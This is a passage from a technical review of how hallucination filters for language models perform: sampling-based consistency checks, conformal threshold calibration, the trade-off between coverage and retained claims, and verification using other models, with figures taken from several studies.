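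The checker has to be capable enough to do the comparison, and Manakul and colleagues found that LLaMA and a smaller version of GPT-3 were not. Among capable models, the choice mattered less. With four samples, the rank correlation was 0.75 when GPT-3 checked its own text and 0.76 when ChatGPT checked it.

The rule that turns a checker's output into a score can have a larger effect. Bouchard and colleagues compared two such rules, entailment and contrasted entailment, for biographies by Llama 4, using the same samples and entailment model. Contrasted entailment ignores the probability that a sample is neutral. Both rules had an AUROC of 0.79, but the expected calibration error, the average gap between the scores of claims and the share of those claims that are true, was 0.10 for entailment and 0.30 for contrasted entailment. A developer who switched between these rules without changing the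 threshold could get very different coverage, even though both scores rank claims equally well.

The best thresholds in Sawczyn and colleagues' correction experiment also show how much the scale can vary between methods. On the GPT-3 passages, the best balance of precision and recall came at 0.3 for FactSelfCheck's text version and 0.75 for SelfCheckGPT, where higher scores are more suspicious. FactSelfCheck therefore did best when it required support from about 70% of samples, and SelfCheckGPT when it required about 25%. One reason could be that SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, and a sample is less likely to support everything in a sentence than to support one fact.

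Their fact-level results differ from those of Noh and colleagues. On the GPT-3 passages, SelfCheckGPT classed only 14% of 5,488 facts as factual, and 74% of those were true. In Noh and colleagues' test, it kept 97% of the claims in biographies. The two studies used different texts and different models to draw the samples, and 68% of the facts in the GPT-3 passages were false, so no single difference explains the gap. Knowing only that a filter uses SelfCheckGPT clearly isn't enough to predict what share of claims it will keep.

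Bouchard and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one dataset works well on another if the scoring rule stays the same. They chose thresholds to maximize F1, which combines precision and recall. With the entailment rule, a threshold tuned on science and geography had an F1 of 0.812 on biographies, compared with 0.840 for one tuned on biographies.

This is weak support for reusing thresholds in a strict filter. About 69% of the biography claims were true, so a filter that deleted nothing would have an F1 of about 0.81. On science and geography, where 73% were true, its F1 would be about 0.85, slightly above the 0.844 that the tuned entailment threshold reached. Maximizing F1 on such data favors thresholds that keep nearly every claim, and any two such thresholds will perform alike. The experiment doesn't show whether a threshold that gives 90% coverage on one subject would do so on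 another.

### How the text is split

Splitting a response into claims instead of sentences gives better rankings. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests on biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, the best AUROC was 0.78 for claims and 0.70 for sentences. Larger units are also more likely to contain an error. In these biographies, 65% of the claims were true, but only 35% of the sentences were. A sentence-level filter would have to delete about two thirds of the sentences to remove every error, and would lose many true claims with them.

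Labels are also less consistent for sentences than for claims. When GPT-4o relabelled samples that Gemini 2.5 Flash had labelled, the two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences. The measured coverage of the same filtered text could therefore change with the labeller, especially if the text is long.

The effect of changing the claim splitter is uncertain because Bouchard and colleagues compared claims with sentences and did not compare different splitters. In a manual check of 410 claims from 15 responses, their splitter had misstated the response in one claim, left 13 without enough context, and missed three others. Errors this rare are unlikely to explain large differences in coverage.

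FactSelfCheck gives a sentence a score of 0.5 if it extracts no facts from the sentence. This happened to 1.2% of sentences in the GPT-3 passages and 6.1% in FavaMultiSamples. A sentence filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep or remove all of these sentences depending on how it treated ties. Drawing more samples wouldn't change their scores, which don't depend on the samples.

### Differences between topics

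Recurrence predicts truth better on some topics than on others. Bouchard and colleagues tested the same five models on biographies and on questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were true in the biographies and 71% in the science and geography responses, but the best AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.67. The science and geography responses also contained more claims, 29 on average compared with 22. At the same threshold, both differences would tend to lower coverage.

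The best scoring rule may also change with the topic. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the scores in each Llama 4 response and compared the average with the share of claims that were true. With entailment scores, the correlation was 0.70 for biographies but only 0.09 for science and geography. With scores that counted only contradictions, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.38. Part of the drop may have occurred because the science and geography questions were all about subjects with long Wikipedia articles. The responses may therefore have differed less in accuracy, which makes a high correlation harder to reach.

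*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found even larger differences in how often errors repeat. The researchers normally drew ten responses per question and grouped those with similar meanings. Among questions the model got wrong, the share whose responses all fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts with easily confused names.

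The two extremes probably exaggerate the difference. AmbigQA questions can have several valid answers, so samples may differ even when the model is not guessing. For the summaries, the program grouped responses by comparing their embeddings, which can miss a difference in one name or figure. With GPT-5.4, entropy based on these groups had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, but a measure that used the exact degree of similarity reached 0.75, so the grouping must have discarded useful differences between responses. With GPT-4.1-mini, the same measure reached only 0.47, so a check that works for one model may fail for another on the same task.

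### Differences between groups of responses

Noh and colleagues grouped the medical answers and biographies from their comparison by risk of false claims, which they scored from the text alone. The score rises with the length of the response, the number of lists or figures, and absolute words such as "always" or "never", and it falls when the text cites evidence. They also grouped medical questions by what the user wanted and biographies by how many people had viewed the person's Wikipedia page. Each cell gives coverage, then retention.

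| Group | SelfCheckGPT | FactSelfCheck, text version | FactSelfCheck, graph version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical answers** | | | |
| Low risk | 64%, 98% | 70%, 86% | 71%, 89% |
| Medium risk | 56%, 98% | 63%, 88% | 60%, 92% |
| High risk | 41%, 97% | 55%, 82% | 58%, 85% |
| User wants information | 49%, 98% | 59%, 85% | 58%, 87% |
| User wants an interpretation | 54%, 98% | 59%, 90% | 63%, 93% |
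| User wants to know what to do | 64%, 95% | 74%, 79% | 73%, 83% |
| **Biographies** | | | |
| Low risk | 19%, 98% | 41%, 78% | 43%, 72% |
| Medium risk | 8%, 96% | 28%, 74% | 32%, 68% |
| High risk | 8%, 97% | 30%, 78% | 35%, 70% |
| Few page views | 11%, 95% | 42%, 69% | 46%, 64% |
| Medium page views | 13%, 97% | 31%, 79% | 27%, 73% |
| Many page views | 11%, 98% | 26%, 82% | 39%, 73% |

Noh and colleagues describe the coverage of sampling-based methods as "very low or unstable". Their table has no run-to-run spread for these methods, so "unstable" here is based on differences between groups and datasets, not between repeated runs.

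SelfCheckGPT's coverage of medical answers is 23 percentage points lower in the high-risk group than in the low-risk group. If the 500 test responses were split equally among the three groups, random sampling would give each group's coverage a standard deviation of at most four points. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and more samples would probably not close it.

Differences in length or accuracy can produce such a gap. If false claims are independent and fairly rare, coverage is roughly $e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the average number of false claims left in a response. Coverage of 64% corresponds to 0.45 false claims per response, and 41% to 0.89. The high-risk answers could have this many if they were twice as long as the low-risk ones and equally accurate, or the same length with twice the error rate. Since the risk score rises with length, longer answers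 probably explain part of the gap. Noh and colleagues don't give response lengths for each group, so the two causes can't be separated. For biographies, the same calculation gives 1.7 false claims per response in the low-risk group and 2.5 in the high-risk group.

Retention barely changes with these differences. Suppose a filter with a fixed threshold keeps 98% of true claims and 85% of false ones, and each response contains 17 claims. If 5% of claims are false, retention is 97.4% and coverage is 48%. If 10% are false, retention is 96.7% but coverage is only 22%. A developer who monitored only how much text the filter deleted would probably not notice the drop in coverage.

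More surprisingly, SelfCheckGPT's coverage was nearly the same in all three page-view groups, even though one might expect a model to be more accurate about famous people. SelfCheckGPT deleted so little that its output was close to the original text, which suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of famous people were error-free about as rarely as those of obscure people.

FactSelfCheck's text version had lower coverage for famous people, falling from 42% to 26% as page views rose. It also kept more of the claims in their biographies, 82% compared with 69%. If biographies in both groups had the average 27 claims, and errors were independent, randomly deleting claims about famous people until 69% remained would raise coverage for that group from 26% to about 32%. The difference in how much was deleted therefore explains perhaps six of the 16 percentage points. The rest could be because false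 claims about famous people recur more often across samples, which would make them harder to detect.

Coverage for the graph version was 46% for people with few page views, 27% for medium and 39% for many, so it doesn't rise or fall steadily with page views. Retention was 73% in both the medium and many groups, so the amount of text deleted can't explain the 12-point difference in coverage between them. With about 167 biographies per group, this difference is a little more than twice its standard error, and some of it may be due to the particular people in each group.

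Because of these gaps, average coverage is a poor guide to how a filter will perform in a particular service. SelfCheckGPT's coverage on medical answers was 56% overall, but it could be closer to 41% in a service whose users mostly receive long answers full of figures. Coverage could also change from month to month as users ask different questions, even if the model, threshold and number of samples stay the same.

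## What happens when the threshold is calibrated to a strict target

Conformal filtering replaces a guessed threshold such as 0.5 with one calculated from labelled responses. Even with a poor score, it reaches its target coverage on average in most tests, but only by deleting most of the text.

### From labels to a threshold

The developer first collects $n$ prompts like those the service will receive and has the model answer them. People or another model then label every claim in the answers as true or false, and the sampling-based check scores the claims as usual.

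For each response $i$, the developer finds the lowest safe threshold $r_i$, the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims in that response. With five samples, scores rise in steps of 1/5, so if the highest-scoring false claim scores 3/5, $r_i$ is 4/5. If the response has no false claims, $r_i$ is 0.

The developer then sorts the $n$ values from smallest to largest and takes the $k$-th, where

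$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad \hat{t} = r_{(k)}$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. The filter applies the same threshold, $\hat{t}$, to every new response. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the only safe choice is to delete every claim. Avoiding this takes at least 9 labelled responses for a 90% target and at least 19 for a 95% target.

Mohri and Hashimoto prove that coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$ if the labelled responses and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ responses is equally probable. This holds when all the prompts are drawn at random from the same source. Under exchangeability, the new response's lowest safe threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It ranks among the first $k$ with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$, and in that case $\hat{t}$ is high enough to remove all the response's false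 claims. If no two responses have the same lowest safe threshold, coverage is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the scores, so the guarantee would hold even if they were random numbers. But the filter would then be as likely to delete a true claim as a false one.

### An example with 19 responses

Suppose that a developer labels 19 responses, draws five samples for each prompt, and gets these results:

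| Highest score of any false claim | Lowest safe threshold | Responses | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no false claims | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/5 | 2/5 | 2 | 6 |
| 2/5 | 3/5 | 3 | 9 |
| 3/5 | 4/5 | 3 | 12 |
| 4/5 | 5/5 | 3 | 15 |
| 5/5 | above 5/5 | 4 | 19 |

For a 75% target, $k$ is 20 × 0.75 = 15. The fifteenth-smallest value is 5/5, so the filter keeps only the claims that all five samples support, and readers still get some text.

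For a 90% target, $k$ is 18, and the eighteenth value belongs to a response with a false claim that every sample supports. No threshold up to 5/5 removes such a claim, so the filter has to delete every claim, leaving all responses empty. Coverage rises to 100% and retention falls to zero. The same happens at any target above 75%, because the four responses in the last row cause the coverage ceiling described earlier.

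The jump is abrupt because many claims share the top score. Adding a small random number to each score can smooth it out. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's confidence ratings cluster on a few values, so they shifted each rating at random by up to 0.01. Mohri and Hashimoto also added random noise, although they had already used GPT-4's confidence ratings to break ties.

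In the example, suppose each of the last four responses has exactly one false claim with a perfect score. Noise puts the perfect-score claims in a random order. At a 90% target, the threshold has to remove three of the four false claims, and the third is on average 60% of the way up that order. The filter therefore deletes about 60% of all perfect-score claims, true and false alike, along with every claim that scored lower. Coverage is now close to 90% and the responses are no longer all empty, but chance alone decides which perfect-score claims a reader sees.

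### The first results

Mohri and Hashimoto's test suggested that this approach could work without removing too many claims. The test is now mainly of historical interest because it was small, with only 50 prompts per dataset, and GPT-4 wrote all the responses. Coverage of biographies rose from roughly 25–30% to 80% with about half of the claims kept. At the 80% target, most biographies lost around half of their claims, so the losses were not confined to the difficult ones.

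The filter could also remove a mistake and leave a useful partial answer. In one maths problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit $i$ and got one of them wrong. With a 90% target, the filter removed the incorrect step and total, which left the user a sum with one term still to work out.

To test the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, set the threshold on 25 responses and measured coverage on the other 25. Coverage was close to the target on average but varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Theory predicts similar variation for samples this small, with a standard deviation of 0.11 at an 80% target and 0.07 at a 90% target if there are no ties.

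Part of this spread comes from measuring coverage on only 25 responses. The rest comes from variation in the threshold, and a developer who calibrates once keeps whatever threshold results. At a 90% target, the true coverage of a threshold based on 50 labelled responses has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so it could easily be 86%. With 1,500 labelled responses, the standard deviation is only 0.8 points, but labelling that many responses means labelling about 25,000 claims in the medical answers that Noh and colleagues used, or about 40,000 in the biographies.

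### Heavier deletion in later tests

Noh and colleagues ran the same single-threshold method on those two datasets. At an 80% target, it reached 81% coverage on the biographies but kept only 2% of the claims, compared with about half in the original test. At the same target, it kept 6% of the medical claims. At a 90% target, it kept 1% of the biography claims and 2% of the medical claims.

Deleting claims at random might have worked as well as the filter did on the biographies. With 27 claims per biography, keeping 2% leaves about half a claim each. Yet 19% of the biographies still contained a false claim, so roughly a third or more of the surviving claims must have been false. If 42% of the original claims were false, the rate Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's biographies of other people, keeping a random 2% would give coverage of about 80%.

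The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap. GPT-4's biographies were more often error-free to begin with than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Mohri and Hashimoto also drew their samples from the model that wrote the responses, while Noh and colleagues probably drew theirs from a different one.

Labelling errors may matter even more, because one true claim wrongly labelled false can raise a response's lowest safe threshold to the top of the scale. Suppose each response contains 15 true claims that every sample supports, and the labeller wrongly rejects 1% of true claims. Then 14% of responses appear to contain a false claim with a perfect score, and the filter can't meet a 90% target without deleting top-scoring claims. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their claims by hand, while language models labelled the biographies and medical answers in the later test.

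Ties are another possible cause. Noh and colleagues don't say how they broke ties for this method. If they had left ties unbroken and the threshold had risen above the top score, every response would have been empty and coverage would have been 100%. The measured coverage of 81% suggests that the threshold fell among the top-scoring claims, perhaps because of random noise. That would also explain why the few claims that passed the filter were so unreliable.

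But a filter can delete most of a text even without ties. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) tested the single-threshold method in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, using eight kinds of text, including biographies and descriptions of films, cities and landmarks. Their score came from the model's own token probabilities rather than from extra samples, so exact ties should be rare. At an 80% target, the filter removed 81–90% of claims written by Mistral-7B and 79–88% of those by the larger Gemma-3-12B, depending on the kind of text.

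For Mistral-7B, the filter removed about 84% of all claims and 82% of the true ones. About 19% of the claims were false, so it must have removed roughly 94% of the false claims. The score separated true claims from false ones only weakly, so a threshold strict enough to catch nearly all the false claims also removed most of the true ones. Errors in GPT-4o's labels probably contributed. When people checked 40 of the labels, most of the disagreements were over correct claims that GPT-4o had marked as incorrect.

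Weaker models and less careful labels could therefore explain much of the drop in retention from one half to less than a fifth. The further drop to 2% is more likely to come from something specific to that test, such as its samples, tied scores or code. Running the same program on both sets of biographies, and reporting how many claims share the top score, would help test these explanations.

### Thresholds that vary with the response

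Coverage under a single threshold also varies by topic, which is possible because the guarantee applies only to the average. With an 80% target, Rubashevskii and colleagues measured coverage of 73% for landmarks and 86% for inventions when Mistral-7B wrote the text. For Gemma-3-12B, coverage ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films.

Cherian and colleagues addressed this by letting the threshold depend on features of the prompt and response. For the medical answers, these were the lengths of the prompt and response, the mean and spread of the response's frequency scores, and the source of the question. The threshold $g(X)$ is a weighted sum of the features $X$. If $d = r - g(X)$ is the gap between a response's lowest safe threshold and the one it gets, the method chooses weights that minimize the average of

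$$\ell_\alpha(d) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,d & \text{if } d \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,|d| & \text{if } d < 0 \end{cases}$$

At a 90% target, fitting penalizes a threshold that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The best fit therefore leaves about 10% of responses with a threshold that is too low. If the features include a marker for each group of prompts, coverage meets the target within every group, on average over calibration sets.

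Varying the threshold can also preserve more text when errors cluster in some answers. Suppose each of 100 answers contains ten claims with perfect scores. In 80 answers all ten claims are true, and in the other 20 five of the ten are false. A single threshold with random tie-breaking has to delete about 87% of the claims to reach 90% coverage, because it treats all the answers alike. If answer length perfectly predicted which answers contained false claims, a varying threshold could keep the 80 error-free answers whole and delete the rest. It would keep 80% of the claims with full coverage. Real features are much less informative than length is in this example, but it shows how two rules can get very different results from the same scores.

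Cherian and colleagues also tried to improve the score by learning a weighted combination of four scores: the frequency score, the model's stated confidence, the probability that it would judge the claim true, and the claim's position in the response. On the medical answers, at a 90% target, the combination kept 39% of claims, compared with 24% for the frequency score alone.

Their other proposal replaces the fixed target with a promised coverage level that varies by response, chosen so that most responses keep at least 70% of their claims. For an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a single threshold set for 90% coverage removed nearly everything, while this method lowered the promised level to 63% and kept almost the whole answer. Promised levels for the medical answers mostly lay between 50% and 85%, and measured coverage matched them well. Readers get a realistic estimate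 of how far to trust each response, but the method doesn't meet a strict target. When Noh and colleagues applied it to biographies and aimed for about the same retention as their own filter, it reached 72% coverage, compared with 90% for theirs.

Even with a fixed target, varying the threshold doesn't always preserve more claims. In tests by Rubashevskii and colleagues, the method of Cherian and colleagues gave more even coverage than a single threshold but removed slightly more claims, 86% against 84% for Mistral-7B and 89% against 83% for Gemma-3-12B. Rubashevskii and colleagues' method estimates the threshold from a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning. For Mistral-7B, it cut the average gap between a category's coverage and the target from 3.6 percentage points to 0.9. It kept about 3.7 claims per response, as the single threshold did, so it evened out coverage by moving deletions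 to the categories that needed them.

### Multiplying the scores

The filter that Noh and colleagues designed takes account of how many claims a response makes. It sorts the claims from the highest score, $s_{(1)}$, to the lowest and keeps the largest number $K$ for which

$$\prod_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)} \ge \tau$$

If the scores were true probabilities and errors were independent, this product would be the probability that every kept claim is true. Setting $\tau$ to 0.9 would then give at least 90% coverage. Suppose every claim scores 0.99. The filter keeps every claim in a five-claim response, since the product is 0.95. It keeps only ten claims in a 20-claim response, because an eleventh would lower the product to 0.895. Applying a threshold of 0.95 to each claim separately would keep all 20, although the response would have an 18% chance of containing an error.

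Real scores are not true probabilities, so Noh and colleagues choose $\tau$ separately for each group from labelled responses, using the same ranking procedure as before. Their appendix describes a somewhat different calculation, which multiplies values of $1-s$ and starts with the lowest-scoring claims. The two products are not equivalent, so the published results may not come from exactly the rule above.

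Their experiment with a frequency score on the medical answers compared all three rules, so it separated the effect of the rule from the effect of the score. Each cell gives coverage, then retention, at a 90% target.

| Risk of false claims | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 94%, 3% | 91%, 41% | 91%, 49% |
| Medium | 89%, 3% | 90%, 39% | 91%, 46% |
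| High | 88%, 1% | 89%, 22% | 90%, 36% |

The score alone can't explain why only 1% to 3% of the text was kept, because the other two rules kept many times more with the same score and similar coverage. The gap is surprisingly large, though. Rubashevskii and colleagues found no such advantage for a varying threshold with their score, so the single-threshold figures here may partly reflect how Noh and colleagues implemented that method. The comparison between the two more elaborate rules is more believable. The product rule's advantage is largest in the high-risk group.

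The product rule is better but recovers only part of the text. At a 95% target, it deleted between 68% and 76% of the claims, with the greatest losses in the high-risk group, where readers most need the filter.

Noh and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for improving the score. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in retention between a filter that uses estimated scores and one that uses the true probabilities, and let $V$ be the average squared error of the scores. They show that

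$$\Delta \le C\,V^{\beta/(\beta+2)}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\beta$ is larger if few claims have true probabilities close to the threshold. With $\beta = 1$, halving the squared error lowers this limit by only about a fifth. The proof is for a plain threshold, not for the product rule, so it supports their design only indirectly.

Requiring reliable coverage in more groups has drawbacks. With responses divided into 24 groups, coverage in each group was close to the target on average but varied widely between runs, because each group had few labelled responses. At a 90% target, a method that guarantees coverage for every group and every range of scores at once kept only 1% to 3% of the claims in biographies, while the paper's own filter kept 23% to 28%.

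Emmenegger and colleagues use a similar product to accept or reject whole responses, which avoids leaving gaps in the text. Their method draws 20 responses to a prompt and returns one whose product is above a calibrated threshold, or else declines to answer. They compared it with a version of the single-threshold filter, using GPT-4o's confidence ratings as scores for both. On maths problems, the filter left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. As the target rose, the new method declined more often, but a larger share of the solutions it returned were complete. On biographies, the new method's responses contained more claims than the filter's non-empty ones but were slightly less likely to be entirely true.

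### Coverage that stays the same at every target

On ExpertQA, the dataset labeled by human experts, the results of two of the three methods barely changed with the target. Each cell again gives coverage, then retention. Here Noh and colleagues' filter used ratings from three language models, while the other two methods used the frequency score.

| Target | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
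|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91%, 13% | 85%, 18% | 80%, 45% |
| 90% | 91%, 13% | 85%, 17% | 90%, 15% |
| 95% | 91%, 13% | 85%, 17% | 95%, 10% |

The single-threshold method deleted far more than it needed to at an 80% target and fell four points short of a 95% target. These results are averages over 30 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The method's proven guarantee should have prevented the shortfall, because the labelled and test responses came from the same dataset. This suggests that the program departed from the procedure in some way.

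Noh and colleagues don't explain the plateau, but saturated scores are a plausible cause. They define the threshold as a value between 0 and 1, and the filter keeps any claim that scores at or above it, so a claim with a score of exactly 1 always survives. If 9% of responses contain a false claim with a perfect score, coverage can't rise above 91%. The correct procedure would delete every claim to meet a 95% target, but a threshold that stops at 1 can't remove claims that score 1. The 80% target would give the same result if the next-highest threshold had coverage below 80%, since the filter would again have to use the highest one.

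This is an inference that could be checked against the scores. If it is right, about 13% of the claims in ExpertQA have the top score, and about 9% of the responses contain a false claim with that score. The filter that used other scores followed the target closely, which is consistent with the frequency score being the problem. However, the single-threshold method reached 95% coverage on the medical answers and biographies, so either few false claims had perfect scores there or the program handled them differently. Saturation also doesn't fully explain why Cherian and colleagues' method stayed at 85%, since a varying threshold should have been able to delete more.

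The plateau also distorts comparisons between methods. At an 80% target, Noh and colleagues' filter kept more than three times as much text as the single threshold did. At 90%, where the plateau happens to be close to the target, the filter kept 15% of the text and the single threshold kept 13%.

### When the prompts change

If users start asking different questions, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. To measure the effect, Noh and colleagues ranked the medical answers by their average SelfCheckGPT score. They then calibrated their own filter mainly on answers that looked factual and tested it mainly on answers that looked likely to contain hallucinations. Coverage fell to 65–77% at an 80% target and to 82–88% at a 90% target.

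They then tried to correct for the change by reweighting, without labelling any new answers. They trained a simple classifier to tell the new responses from the old ones, using the mean and spread of the SelfCheckGPT scores and the lengths of the prompt and response. If the classifier gives a response $x$ a probability $q(x)$ of being new, its weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}$$

They resampled the labelled responses in proportion to these weights and calibrated the filter again. A labelled response with $q = 0.9$ has a weight of 9, while one with $q = 0.1$ has a weight of 1/9, so old responses that resemble the new ones dominate the result. These are the results at an 80% target, with coverage first and then retention:

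| Risk of false claims | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 68%, 83% | 76%, 72% |
| Medium | 65%, 77% | 84%, 56% |
| High | 77%, 62% | 75%, 67% |

Reweighting brought the low- and medium-risk groups closer to the target but made the high-risk group slightly worse. At a 90% target, it raised coverage to 93% in the low-risk group and 94% in the medium-risk group, which was more than necessary. Retention fell from 57% to 35% in the low-risk group and from 55% to 27% in the medium-risk group.

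The correction is rough partly because few of the labelled responses resembled the new ones (the classifier separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.94), so the new threshold depended heavily on those few. Reweighting also assumes that responses with the same features are as likely to contain errors as before. This may hold when users change what they ask, but it could easily fail when a developer replaces the model, in which case new labels would be safer.

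## Whether evidence from outside the model does better

Calibration can bring a filter's coverage to its target, but how much text the filter keeps depends heavily on the score. If recurrence scores are poor mainly because a model repeats its own mistakes, evidence from another model or from documents should let a filter keep more text at the same coverage. The results so far support this only in part. Other models catch many repeated errors in short answers, but different models also make some of the same errors. In the closest available comparison, ratings from three outside models improved retention by at most five percentage points at a 90% coverage target. Filters that check claims against documents also delete most of the text at a 95% target.

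### Rephrased questions and a second model

A repeated error may depend on the wording of the question or on the model that answers it. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) checks for both. In the paper's example, the number 3691 is prime, but a model answers that it isn't because 7 and 13 divide it. Three more samples give the same wrong answer, although one lists the divisors as 7 and 19. The same model answers correctly when asked whether 3691 has any factors besides itself and one, and a second model answers correctly with either wording.

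SAC3 has a language model write several rephrasings of the question and discards any that change its meaning. The original model answers the rephrased questions, and a second model, the verifier, answers both the original and the rephrased ones. A checker then compares each new question-answer pair with the original pair. The comparison includes the questions because a rephrasing can reverse the correct answer. For example, "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have divisors other than 1 and itself?"

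Each comparison counts as 0 if the two pairs agree and 1 if they don't. Let $Z_Q$ be the average for the original model's answers to the rephrased questions, $Z_M$ the average for the verifier's answers to the original question, and $Z_{QM}$ the average for the verifier's answers to the rephrased ones. The final score is

$$Z = Z_Q + \lambda\,(Z_M + Z_{QM})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the verifier's weight and is normally 1. In the prime number example, ordinary self-consistency gives a score of 0, the least suspicious value possible, while SAC3 gives 3, the most suspicious.

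On two sets of open-ended questions, SAC3 had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.77, 13.8 and 6.7 points higher than self-consistency. It reached 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of yes-or-no questions, but these results are less informative. One of the sets asked only about prime numbers, so the right answer was always yes, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the false answers themselves. A detector that flagged every "no" would have had a perfect score on that set.

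SAC3 would require many model calls for long text, because a developer would have to turn each claim into a question. With three rephrasings and one sample per question from each model, it needs seven new answers and seven comparisons per claim, or 189 of each for a biography with 27 claims.

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) uses groups of models from a pool of 15 and calculates semantic entropy over their combined answers. If one of five models always gives the same wrong answer and the other four agree on a different answer, the entropy is 0.50, compared with 0 for the first model's samples alone.

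### Evidence from a verifier's internal states

Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors often differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They used this difference to build a cross-model probe.

A probe is a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to predict whether an answer is wrong, using a language model's internal activations as input. The verifier doesn't answer the question itself. It reads the question along with the first model's answer, and a second probe makes a prediction from the verifier's activations. If $s_M$ is the error score from the first model's probe and $s_V$ the score from the verifier's, the combined score is

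$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

Tan and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying values between 0 and 1 on separate validation data. They used Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier for the other three models and Llama-3.1-70B as the verifier for Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives AUROC on self-consistent errors for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other, which is harder than training and testing on the same one.

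| Model that answered | SciQ: own probe → with verifier | TriviaQA: own probe → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.74 → 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.77 → 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.79 → 0.88 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.69 → 0.79 |

The verifier helped in all eight cases. Semantic entropy had scored around 0.5 on these errors, so this is good evidence that information from outside the model's samples can reveal errors that sampling misses.

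The improvement may come more from the verifier's knowledge than from its independence. Tan and colleagues compared four verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, where the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. With a 3-billion-parameter verifier, the combined score's AUROC rose to 0.836 for a Qwen model and 0.845 for a Llama model. With a verifier of at least 70 billion parameters, it rose to 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama. Switching to a different family therefore added about 0.01, while using a much larger model added more than 0.03. With the large Qwen verifier, the best $\lambda$ was 1, which means the combined score did not use the first model's activations.

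The probe needs labelled answers and a verifier whose activations the developer can read, which rules out most commercial models as verifiers. Tan and colleagues also tested it only on short answers, so its effect on the coverage of long responses is unknown.

### Errors that models share

A second model may remove fewer of the repeated errors than the 9.6% overlap suggests. That figure comes from one pair of models, and the second was five times as large as the first and probably knew many of the answers. It also leaves out errors that the second model repeated in most of its samples but not all. If the figure held more generally, a second model could remove about nine tenths of the repeated errors. If 10% of responses contained a repeated error, a filter that required consistent support from both models could then raise its coverage ceiling from 90% to about 99%.

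Other studies look only at questions that both models get wrong, and they find much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) includes multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, so two models choosing among those at random would match a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same developer and also when they were more accurate, so better models may not make better independent checks.

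*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A filter could instead delete any claim that one model rejects, which would catch more errors but also delete more true claims.

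These figures are compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%. Suppose the second model is wrong on only 12% of the questions where the first model repeats an error, but gives the same wrong answer in 80% of those cases. The overlap is then 0.12 × 0.8, or 9.6%. Matches are also more likely on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones, because multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers.

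Models share errors in open-ended text too. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined Rust code that referred to software components that don't exist. Of the invented modules, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other inventions. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data cause the shared module errors, while the other inventions depend more on context. A second model should therefore be better at catching some kinds of false claim than others.

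In an exploratory check, Ding also found that confident errors recurred across models from different companies more often than chance would predict. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often all 67 models it tested failed on the same question. If this happens on a share $\beta$ of questions, no method that selects among the models' answers can be right more than $1-\beta$ of the time. $\beta$ was above zero for open-ended maths and coding problems and for GPQA questions without answer options, but close to zero for GPQA questions with options, because when dozens of models choose from four options, at least one is likely to be right by luck.

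Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps explain why a different model may be of limited help. Suppose two models judge the same false claims and wrongly accept them at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

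If each model has a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving one model's error rate reduces it to 6.3%. A more accurate checker can therefore help more than a more independent one.

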